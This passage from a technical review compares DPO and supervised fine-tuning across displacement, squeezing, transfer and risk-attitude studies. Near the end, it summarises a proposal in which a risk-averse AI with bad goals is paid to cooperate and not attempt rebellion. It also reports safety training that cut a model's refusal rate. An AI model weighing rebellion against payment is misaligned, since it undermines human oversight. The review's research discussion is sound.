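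$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, a fully converged model reproduces the distribution of chosen answers, which is also what SFT aims for. At the more usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen answers to its frequency among the rejected ones is raised to the tenth power. If an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers, its original odds relative to an answer equally common in both sets are multiplied by 1,024. Full convergence would therefore exaggerate any difference between the two sets, even a surface feature only slightly more common in one. Developers usually stop long before that, often after one pass through the data.

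Real networks also lack a fixed list of features. They generate an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of each token depends on those before it. If two answers begin with the same words, the contributions of those words cancel exactly. After the first difference, an identical word has a different context in each answer, so its contributions may be similar but don't necessarily cancel. Two answers that differ only in a late correction are therefore closer to the ideal minimal pair than two separately written answers with the same meaning.

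Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, measured what the rejected half of the gradient does. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO and recorded the fully trained model's answers to prompts outside the training data. For each copy of the model saved during training, they then calculated whether a small step on the chosen half alone, or on the rejected half alone, would make those answers more likely.

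On new prompts from the same collection as the training data, the chosen half moved the model toward its final answers, and the rejected half had no clear effect. On prompts from a different collection, the chosen half moved the model toward its final answers early in training, while the rejected half moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters showed a similar late effect.

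This is the most direct evidence that rejected answers have a particular influence outside the training distribution. It does not show that the influence is good, because the final answers are only the ones the model ended up giving. Wang and colleagues note that the contrast does not by itself mean better or worse performance. The requests for help in the second collection were also much like those in the first, so the transfer was fairly near.

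### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss can fall without the chosen answer becoming more likely, as in the earlier backup example. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case with three possible answers.

| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A model with zero DPO loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
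| The only model with zero SFT loss | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss approaches zero as the probability of the rejected answer approaches zero, provided that the chosen answer keeps some probability. The remaining probability can go to an answer that nobody has judged.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) and *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) trace the problem to the rejected answer's growing influence. The loss depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it becomes more sensitive to changes in the smaller one. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.004, a small absolute change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss 100 times as much as an equal change in the chosen answer's.

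Yan and colleagues studied a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen answers became more likely at first. As the probability of the rejected answers approached zero, the chosen answers also became less likely, and the two unseen answers became more likely.

This sensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. If each answer's score depended only on its own weight, a DPO step would raise the chosen answer's score, lower the rejected answer's and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen answer would always gain probability. It can lose probability only if the answers share features, so that lowering the rejected answer's score also lowers the chosen answer's.

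In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen answers. In their simplest experiment, a model had to say in a single token whether it agreed with a statement. They gave it one round of SFT on the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

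A log-linear model with one feature shows how a preference for "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes". The feature measures how strongly an answer disagrees, with 0 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". The chosen answer has less of the feature than the rejected one, so DPO lowers the feature's weight. The starting probabilities are made up and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Change in the weight | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | DPO loss |
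|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.598 |
| −4 | 0.87 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | 0.513 |

The loss falls steadily while the model comes to say "Yes", the opposite of the "No" it was taught. Training has moved it past the chosen answer, "No", and further away from the rejected one, "Never", as in the pigeons' peak shift. Whether "No" loses probability depends on the starting point, and it does here because "Yes" was initially more likely than "Never".

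The same thing can happen in safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues found that displacement was worst when the two answers were similar inside the model. They measure this by adding up the network's internal representations across all the tokens of each answer, to get a vector $H$ for each, and computing

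$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two answers in a pair are more similar. Removing high-scoring pairs preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

This advice seems to conflict with the case for minimal pairs, which are similar by design. The conflict depends partly on which feature remains after the cancellation. "No" and "Never" differ only in how strongly they express disagreement, while "Yes" and "No" differ in whether they express it at all, which is the feature that matters. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but lowercase "yes" and other variants with the same meaning became more likely. Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign.

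Benign displacement partly resembles the generalization a developer wants, because probability moves from one cautious answer to other cautious answers. This is more likely when the two answers in a pair differ only in the deep feature, but their similarity may also make the displacement larger. Nobody seems to have measured whether minimal pairs for a disposition such as caution cause harmful displacement, so a developer should check the model's outputs after training as well as the loss.

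### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland described a related problem, which they called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely answer. This happens because a gradient step that lowers one answer's score raises each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability.

The table shows one such step, of size 1, in a model with a separate score for each of four answers.

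| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A, the most likely answer, gains ten points, with the rest coming from B and C. B's probability therefore falls even if B is the chosen answer. Pushing down A raises the probability of all the other answers.

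In DPO, the step on the chosen answer would exactly offset these gains if both answers were single tokens after the same prompt. In longer answers, the two steps act in different contexts once the wording diverges, so the squeezing can persist. Yin and colleagues tracked it in three small models that write code. During DPO, the probability of the chosen solution, the rejected solution and every tracked variant of either fell. The chosen solution lost probability even when SFT preceded DPO.

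Yin and colleagues argue that moving probability away from the chosen answer is sometimes useful. If a task has answers that are simply correct, moving probability away from one of them can only hurt. But if the chosen answer is a program that works but is slower than it could be, the program the model now makes most likely may be better than any in the data, although the loss does not ensure this.

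Later work also suggests that unlikely negatives cause much of the trouble. For models that combine images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes it to "easy" rejected answers, which produce large, noisy updates even though the model already avoids them. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The paper recommends a training method that discourages sharp curvature.

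Another remedy is to add SFT on the chosen answer to the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues calculate that with common settings, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen answer at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does. Comparing SFT with this kind of DPO therefore largely means comparing SFT with itself plus a small push away from the rejected answers. Their own method instead limits how much the loss can fall when the probability of the rejected answer is driven toward zero.

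### Which pairs work

If selection supplies the information, a model might learn more when the rejected answers are much worse. To test this, Pan and colleagues used a reward model, a program trained to score answers, to rank five answers to each prompt. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of these answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | General conversation | Truthfulness |
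|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the model learns mainly from the chosen answers. In conversation, the quality of the chosen answer made a difference of more than ten points, while the quality of the rejected answer made a difference of about three. In another test, where the chosen answers were identical, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

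The experiment varied how bad the rejected answers were, but not the way in which they were bad. A single quality score combines accuracy, tone, length and much else, and the feature account predicts that it would do little to isolate any one of them. The benchmarks also reward generally good answers, which good examples already supply. The result gives reason to doubt that bad answers help merely by being bad, but it is little evidence about minimal pairs for a single disposition.

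*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) supports a different view, that a model can learn from the difference between two mediocre answers. Its experiments start from the same model as those of Pan and colleagues. When a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers, the average result was 0.4 points better than with the original preference data, whose chosen answers came from strong models. Training on pairs whose chosen answers came from another small model raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.5 points, although that small model was worse at it than the model being trained.

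The gradients explain how this is possible. Suppose quality is a single feature, on which the model averages 5, the chosen answer scores 4 and the rejected one 2. SFT pushes quality by $4 - 5 = -1$, down toward the chosen answer's score. DPO pushes it up by $4 - 2 = 2$. Here the rejected answer provides a comparison that shows which direction raises quality, which the chosen answer alone cannot do.

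The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions do. Even the worst combination in Pan and colleagues' table doubled the conversation score, from 12.7 to 25.8, so weak chosen answers did help there. But with another set of prompts, pairing low-quality chosen answers with the worst rejected ones cut the model's instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5. Even when the chosen answers are better on average, training can also teach the model any other differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

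On-policy answers, which the model writes during training, help for a different reason. The model already assigns them fairly high probability, so lowering the probability of one is more like pushing down A than D in the table above. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason on-policy DPO often does better. It also proposes training the model on the rejected answers before DPO to make them more likely, and reports that confidence in other answers then fell more slowly. In Yan and colleagues' small network, displacement was mildest when both answers in each pair started out likely.

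The chosen answer should not be too unlikely under the model either. The *Index SLM Technical Report* explains that its model assigned a very low probability to human-written refusals, and that training toward them made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals the model had generated itself avoided both problems.

On-policy answers also help more when the chosen answers are good. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of their data with on-policy answers, the conversation score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. This is consistent with their proof that random on-policy negatives reduce DPO to SFT, because in practice people sample several answers and select among them, so the negatives aren't random.

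These results support training a disposition by sampling many answers from the model and selecting a pair that differs in the disposition but matches in length, tone and detail. Joshi and He's experiments suggest that the kind of mistake should also vary across pairs, so that learning one sign of caution doesn't keep the model from learning the others.

Training on clearly contrasting answers may still fail if the model almost never shows the desired behaviour. In an informal online exchange, researchers reported trying to make a model talk like a pirate with DPO. Every chosen answer was in pirate speech and every rejected one in ordinary English, but the training did not generally teach the model to do it. One of them later added a request to play a fictional character to every training and test prompt, and a larger model then talked like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. The model's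 size may have contributed to the improvement.

The cue probably helped by making pirate speech less unlikely at the start. DPO rewards relative change. If a pirate answer's probability rises from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$ while the ordinary answer's stays the same, the DPO loss at a $\beta$ of 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.10. Most of the pressure to change disappears, even though the model will still almost never produce the pirate answer. The SFT loss is still about 46 at that point, so SFT would continue to raise the answer's probability. Contrastive pairs can strengthen a model's preference between behaviors it already shows, but a disposition it hardly ever shows may need imitation training, or at least a prompt that brings it out, before a rejected answer can help.

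## Comparisons on reasoning, vision and summarization tasks, 2023 to 2026

Experiments are needed to show whether training on rejected answers helps on new tasks, because gradients can show only what those answers change. In an influential early comparison in 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained some language models by imitation alone and others by imitation followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure from which DPO derives. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, but gave less varied answers.

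The reinforcement-trained models had an extra training stage and extra data, so the comparison could not show which of these helped. Some later studies matched the two methods more closely.

### Matched data in vision-language models

Two of the closest matches involve vision-language models. In *Metis-SPECS*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to put its reasoning and final answer between particular tags. In their main set of 9,155 pairs, both answers reach the correct result, but the rejected one has missing or misplaced tags. They compared SFT on the chosen answers, DPO on the pairs, and a loss that adds the two.

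The transfer test changed the tag names from "think" and "answer" to "cot" and "response", and the prompt stated the new names. A model would pass if it had learned to follow the prompt's format and fail if it had learned to write particular words.

SFT improved fastest on the trained format but did poorly on the new one. DPO learned more slowly and transferred better. The combined loss did best overall on a score that Chen and colleagues call the generalization factor:

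$$\Gamma = \frac{5\,G_{\text{old}}\,G_{\text{new}}}{4\,G_{\text{old}} + G_{\text{new}}}$$

$G_{\text{old}}$ and $G_{\text{new}}$ are the model's gains over its untrained version on the old and new formats. The score gives more weight to gains on the new format. A model that gained 40 points on the old format and 10 on the new would score 11.8, while one that gained 30 and 20 would score 21.4.

DPO may have helped because it disturbed an existing skill less than imitation did. The untrained model already got the format right in about 42% of its responses to the training questions. The usual explanation, that rejected answers help by ruling out a narrow rule, is probably wrong here. These pairs can't separate the narrow rule, "write the word 'think'", from the broader one, "use the tags in the prompt", because no rejected answer uses a different set of tags. Rejected answers with the wrong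 tag names would have tested the usual explanation directly.

The success of the combined loss also makes it harder to compare DPO with SFT. DPO alone lowered the probability of the chosen answers, and adding SFT prevented this. Cho and colleagues calculate that such a mixture is mostly imitation at common settings, so a small push away from rejected answers may have been enough to improve imitation considerably.

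Chen and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which makes this one of the few studies to measure preparation for future learning. The model that began with the combined loss averaged 50.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 47.7 for the one that began with SFT and 43.3 for the original model. Before this last stage, the combined-loss model also kept a slightly wider range of plausible next words than the SFT model, the opposite of the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues found.

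In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on a wider range of visual tasks. Despite the title, their main experiments use DPO as the example of reinforcement learning. They joined Qwen2.5 language models to image encoders, which turn pictures into a form the language models can use. They then trained each combination with SFT or DPO on the same number of examples, usually 20,000.

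DPO's advantage over SFT was larger on questions that relied more on the picture. With one medium-sized encoder, DPO led by 4.2 percentage points on reading text and charts, 2.4 on other visual questions, and about 0.3 on questions that relied mainly on scientific or mathematical knowledge. DPO also needed less data. A smaller model averaged 60.4 after DPO on 3,000 preference pairs and 59.5 after SFT on 40,000 good answers.

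The pairs suggest why. In one, both answers say that a room has curtains, but one says they have a floral pattern and the other says they are white. Much of what the two answers share cancels in the DPO loss, which leaves a detail that the model can check only against the picture. SFT also rewards the model for predicting the rest of the sentence, much of which it could guess without the picture.

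Song and colleagues detached the encoders and tested how well a simple classifier could recognize objects from their output. Encoders trained with DPO did better by almost two percentage points in two of the combinations. Classifying objects is unlike answering questions, so this is better evidence of transfer than the benchmark scores. However, all the models had already imitated 3.2 million examples before the comparison began, so training on another 20,000 good answers may have added little.

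### Accidental features and the choice of task

Both methods reward an accidental feature when the chosen answers share it and the rejected ones lack it. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. In one dataset, correct answers to questions about a document contained a date and incorrect ones did not. In another, the answer to every affected mathematics problem was between 1 and 5. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples.

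They trained three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and tested them on a wider range of questions. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

| Task and accidental pattern | SFT, 10% affected | SFT, 90% affected | DPO, 10% affected | DPO, 90% affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Mathematics: certain common words | 55.1% | 56.7% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
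| Documents: certain common words | 46.6% | 46.9% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Documents: a date | 39.9% | 42.3% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| Documents: "no answer" always correct | 46.5% | 10.8% | 30.9% | 28.4% |

DPO was more accurate in mathematics. SFT was more accurate on questions about documents, except on the dataset in which 90% of the examples taught the model to reply that the document contained no answer. On that dataset, SFT lost more than 35 points and DPO lost 2.5.

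The ranking therefore depends on whether one values high accuracy or resistance to bad data. DPO's accuracy hardly changed in any row, which could mean that it resisted the accidental patterns or that it changed the models very little. DPO made one pass through the data, while SFT made three at nearly seven times the learning rate. Scores for the untrained models would help separate these explanations, but the results table does not include them. Accuracy also cannot show whether a model learned to add needless dates, since a correct answer can contain one.

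DPO and SFT both often failed almost completely on tests of whether models follow unusual instructions. With one set of constraints, DPO succeeded 12% to 13% of the time and SFT never did. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task.

### A better score and a larger gap

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* compares SFT with five ways of learning from preferences. Its summarization test uses the same shift from Reddit to news that Kirk and colleagues studied. The table shows how often another language model judged Llama-3.1-8B's summary better than a human-written one. PPO and GRPO are forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training.

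| Training | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| SFT, then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |

On news, the three preference methods performed almost equally well, and much better than SFT on Reddit alone. The paper concludes from DPO's large gap that DPO specializes too much in its training domain. But the untrained model's gap was already 29 points, so most of DPO's gap may reflect how much harder the news task was for this model. A gap can also be small because a model does badly on the training domain, as the PPO model did.

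DPO's 22-point lead over SFT on news may come partly from extra training rather than from rejected answers, because DPO was applied after SFT. SFT nearly matched DPO without any rejected answers when its data included news. SFT on news summaries written by a larger model scored 83.4%. Adding DPO, with those summaries as the chosen answers and the original human summaries as the rejected ones, lowered the score to 78.5%.

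The results on variety agree with those of Kirk and colleagues. SFT on Reddit scored 0.46 and DPO scored 0.24 on a measure of how much a model's summaries of the same text differ in meaning. Models trained with SFT, DPO or similar methods on the larger model's summaries scored only 0.07 to 0.08. Many of their summaries followed one template beginning "The article discusses", whatever the subject. The judge did not penalize this, so a model can have a high win rate even when its summaries have become less varied.

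When the same models learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered cooking questions, the methods hardly differed. Llama won 60.1% of comparisons after SFT, 61.5% after SFT and DPO, and 61.4% with no training at all. With a judge told to mark down answers in the wrong style for cooking, the first two scores fell to 57.1% and 57.6%. Since neither method noticeably improved on the untrained model, this test provides little evidence about which one transfers better.

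*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* includes a safety test that comes closer to measuring a disposition. Models were trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. After SFT, an automatic filter classified only about 39% to 42% of their answers as safe. OLMo-3-7B reached 58.1% when DPO replaced SFT as its first stage of training, and 76.5% with KTO, which learns from separate answers labelled good or bad. Rejected answers seem to have helped in this test, but pairing them with chosen ones was not essential.

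In this dataset, the chosen answer is the safer of two but can still be unsafe. SFT may therefore have taught the models to copy unsafe answers, while DPO and KTO could learn from the difference between the two answers. However, SFT on a larger model's answers brought OLMo to 95.6% on the new requests, and following it with DPO cut this to 63.1%. KTO and odds ratio preference optimization kept the score above 95%. The filter would pass a refusal of a harmless request, so the test cannot detect too much caution.

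### When imitation of reasoning generalizes

The view that imitation transfers poorly comes in large part from "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" (Chu et al., 2025). Chu and colleagues found that performance on new versions of a card game and a navigation task kept falling as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continued. Later evidence makes it seem less likely that this is a general property of imitation.

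*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on models that imitate written reasoning as well as final answers. It describes a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues in which performance on new kinds of task fell and then recovered as training continued. A researcher who stopped during the fall would conclude that imitation generalizes badly. Another group found that performance rose early and then declined. Yu and colleagues suggest that the groups' different test tasks may explain the conflict.

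Ren and colleagues, among others, link better transfer to longer written reasoning, sufficient training, good data and a strong base model. Weak models may fail to learn the complex patterns in long solutions. Data quality seems to matter more than quantity, and fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning. In one study, imitation with varied prompts transferred better than reinforcement learning. In another, imitating incorrect reasoning improved performance on new tasks, so models can learn something useful from flawed examples even when they aren't labeled as wrong.

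Yu and colleagues caution that many of these findings are correlations. Longer solutions, for instance, may also differ in structure or come from a different teacher. The training conditions still matter when comparing SFT with DPO, because a short SFT run on narrow data may produce imitation's weakest results.

An experiment on instruction following shows how much the data can matter when the method stays the same. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 541 groups of ten closely related prompts. One prompt might ask for a blog post of at least 400 words and another for around 450. A model passes a group only if it satisfies all ten prompts. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed only 78.4% of the groups.

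Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT for 312 steps on one of two datasets. Training on general instructions made the model slightly less reliable. Training on good answers to prompts similar, but not identical, to those in the test steadily raised its score to more than 45%. Imitation can therefore teach a model to handle small changes in wording when its examples contain such changes. This is near transfer, since the training and test prompts came from the same original collection.

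### A theory of which strategies survive

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why the results vary. In its simplified setup, a language model answers a problem by choosing a strategy from a fixed list and carrying it out. Training changes how likely the model is to choose each strategy, and those changes carry over to new problems that resemble the training problems.

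For a new problem $x'$, let $c_i$ measure its similarity to training problem $i$. Each strategy $z$ then receives a total:

$$T(z) = \sum_i c_i \,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ works on training problem } i]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the strategy works and 0 otherwise. Let $S$ be the set of strategies with the highest total. Under the theory's assumptions, if reinforcement learning runs to completion with a vanishingly small penalty for drift, only the strategies in $S$ survive. They keep the relative odds they had in the untrained model, $\pi_0$:

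$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x') = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x')}{\sum_{k \in S}\pi_0(k \mid x')} \quad \text{for } z \in S$$

SFT follows a similar rule but counts only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. Suppose strategies A and B both work on two training problems, C works on neither, and the teacher always uses A. The new problem resembles both equally. With made-up starting probabilities, the theory gives these results.

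| Model | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After SFT | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning helps if the new problem requires B, which SFT removes. SFT does much better if the problem requires A, and both methods do harm if it requires C. If the teacher had used A on one problem and B on the other, the model would have kept both strategies after SFT, which is another reason to include varied good answers in imitation data.

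In this theory, reinforcement learning transfers more widely because it rewards every strategy that works, not because it learns something special from failures. The theory does not cover DPO. Like a demonstration, a DPO pair presents one good answer. If the rejected answer is a poor attempt at another valid strategy, DPO might also make that strategy less likely.

Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics and tested them on coding, knowledge, planning and general abilities. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks it made one model better and the other worse. SFT on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model made Gemma worse on every type of task outside mathematics, but it improved Qwen on some tests of knowledge and planning. On one difficult science test, Qwen did better after SFT than after reinforcement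 learning.

The theory can explain the difference between the models if Qwen's own strategies were closer to its teacher's. Learning rates may also have contributed, since the rate for SFT was 50 times that for reinforcement learning. A comparison of Qwen's solutions before and after reinforcement learning partly supports the theory. The average number of distinct strategies in a sample of answers to the same question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model, so training also brought out strategies that had been rare or absent.

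### Skill and format compared with dispositions

Apart from the safety test, these experiments measure conformity to a format or skills such as solving problems and describing pictures. Their results may not apply to dispositions such as caution. Unlike skill at mathematics, caution can be excessive. A model also has to notice for itself when a situation calls for caution, whereas a prompt usually makes clear that it calls for mathematics or a certain format. DPO's advantage on visual details is therefore weak evidence that it would make caution generalize further than SFT would.

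The table compares the studies by how well they matched the methods and how far they moved from the training tasks.

| Study | Same data and starting model? | Size of the shift | Better on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | No, reinforcement learning followed imitation | Moderate: Reddit to news | Reinforcement learning |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, apart from the rejected answers | Very small: renamed tags | DPO over SFT, with the two combined best overall |
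| Song and colleagues | Yes, apart from the rejected answers | Varied: standard visual tasks and object recognition | DPO, mainly on visual detail |
| Shuieh and colleagues | Yes, but with different learning rates and numbers of passes | Small: the same tasks without the accidental pattern | DPO in mathematics, SFT on most document questions |
| *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, summaries | No, DPO followed SFT | Moderate: Reddit to news | DPO over SFT when both used only Reddit |
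| The same study, advice | No, DPO followed SFT | Small: engineering to cooking | Neither |
| The same study, safety | Same starting model for OLMo without a prior SFT stage | Moderate: cybercrime to violence | KTO, then DPO, then SFT |
| Dong and colleagues | Same starting model, two datasets for SFT | Very small: related prompts | SFT on related prompts over SFT on general ones |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same starting models, different data | Large: mathematics to other subjects | Mixed, with more widespread losses after SFT |

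## Two studies of risk attitudes with opposite rankings, 2025 and 2026

Attitude to risk is a disposition, but researchers can score it almost as exactly as arithmetic. They choose a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the right choice is the option with the highest average utility, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is cautious enough. A program can also generate any number of new questions, raise the stakes, and detect both too much and too little caution.

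Two studies used this approach. Wang and colleagues, in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found that DPO did better than imitation training (SFT), while Zhang and colleagues found that SFT did better. But the comparisons measured different things, and their results nearly agree where they overlap most.

### Constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion

Many of the targets in the first study follow a rule called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

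$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $x$ is the prize and $\gamma$ sets the attitude to risk. When $\gamma$ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so $\log x$ replaces it. A chooser with $\gamma = 0$ is risk-neutral and cares only about the average payout. A positive $\gamma$ means the chooser is risk-averse, and a negative $\gamma$ means it is risk-seeking.

Suppose option A pays \$900 or \$100 on a coin toss, and option B pays \$500 or \$400. The table shows the guaranteed amount each chooser would value as much as each option.

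| Chooser | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, $\gamma = 0$ | \$500 | \$450 | A |
| Slightly risk-averse, $\gamma = 0.71$ | \$356 | \$448 | B |
| Moderately risk-averse, $\gamma = 1$ | \$300 | \$447 | B |
| Risk-seeking, $\gamma = -5$ | \$802 | \$463 | A |

The aversion is relative, meaning that if every prize were ten times larger, every amount in the table would be too, and nobody's choice would change.

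Zhang and colleagues used constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) instead, where the stakes do matter:

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.01 per dollar. A coin toss for \$10 or nothing is then worth \$4.88, close to its average payout of \$5. A toss for \$100 is worth \$38, and a toss for \$1,000 only \$69.31. Raising the prize further adds almost nothing, so this chooser would take a sure \$70 over a coin toss for any amount.

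CARA is attractive for AI safety because of that ceiling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the proposal behind the second study, argues that an AI with bad goals but a strong aversion to risk would prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. People could then pay it to cooperate. But developers can afford to train it only on small sums, so its caution has to carry over to enormous ones.

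### DPO ahead on lotteries like those in training

Wang and colleagues generated pairs of lotteries with average payouts between \$100 and \$1,000. They simulated choices between the lotteries for each of six target utility functions, with some randomness, so that the choice was usually the option with higher utility. They then trained six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each on those choices. SFT trained a model to output the label of the chosen option, such as "A". DPO trained it to raise the probability of that label relative to the other one.

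The table gives the average accuracy of the six models on new lotteries from the same generator. The last column gives the target function's own score, which is below 100% because of the randomness. Under prospect theory, payouts below a reference point, here \$500, count as losses and weigh more heavily than gains.

| Target | SFT | DPO | Target function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA, $\gamma = 1$ | 83.2% | 89.7% | 94.3% |
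| CRRA, $\gamma = 0.71$ | 83.7% | 90.5% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, $\gamma = -5$ | 87.7% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| CARA, weaker aversion | 79.2% | 91.9% | 98.7% |
| CARA, stronger aversion | 80.0% | 88.8% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 82.5% | 88.6% | 94.7% |

DPO did better than SFT in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target, but its lead was much larger on the models built on Llama than on the Qwen models. DPO averaged 90.9% and SFT 76.5% across the three Llama-based models, compared with 91.2% and 88.9% across the three Qwen models.

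All four exceptions were Qwen models learning a CARA target. On the stronger CARA target, SFT led on all three Qwen models, by 0.3, 5.8 and 2.0 points. That target's $\alpha$ of 0.008 per dollar is the closest to the one Zhang and colleagues used, and their main model was also a Qwen. The methods therefore ranked in the same order in both studies when the target and model family were similar, though the margin was small in the first.

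DPO's lead elsewhere cannot come from extra information in the rejected answers. When there are only two labels, knowing the right one reveals the wrong one. Let $m$ be the log-odds of the chosen label against the other. If the model gives almost no probability to anything else, the two losses for one example are

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

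where $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the value of $m$ in the reference model. The curve is the same, with a different scale and starting point. The lead may instead reflect how well the shared learning rate suited each method. One Llama-based model scored 57.6% after SFT, little better than tossing a coin, which looks more like unfinished training than a limit on what good answers can teach.

The randomness in the training choices may also have favoured DPO. If the target function picks A 80% of the time, a perfect imitator does too, and matches a fresh choice by the target only 68% of the time. DPO with a $\beta$ below 1 exaggerates the odds, so a fully trained model would pick A nearly every time and match 80% of the time. This effect can at most double the target function's own error rate, so it could explain up to 5.7 points of DPO's 6.5-point lead on the first target, but only 1.3 of its 12.7 points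 on the weaker CARA target.

Wang and colleagues also ran three tests of transfer, but they discuss results only for models trained with DPO. The study therefore provides no evidence that DPO transfers better than SFT.

In the first of these tests, the models chose among four lotteries instead of two. Accuracy on the CRRA target with $\gamma = 1$ fell from an average of 89.7% to 76.7%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. The target function's own score fell by eight points, so the randomness accounts for much of the drop.

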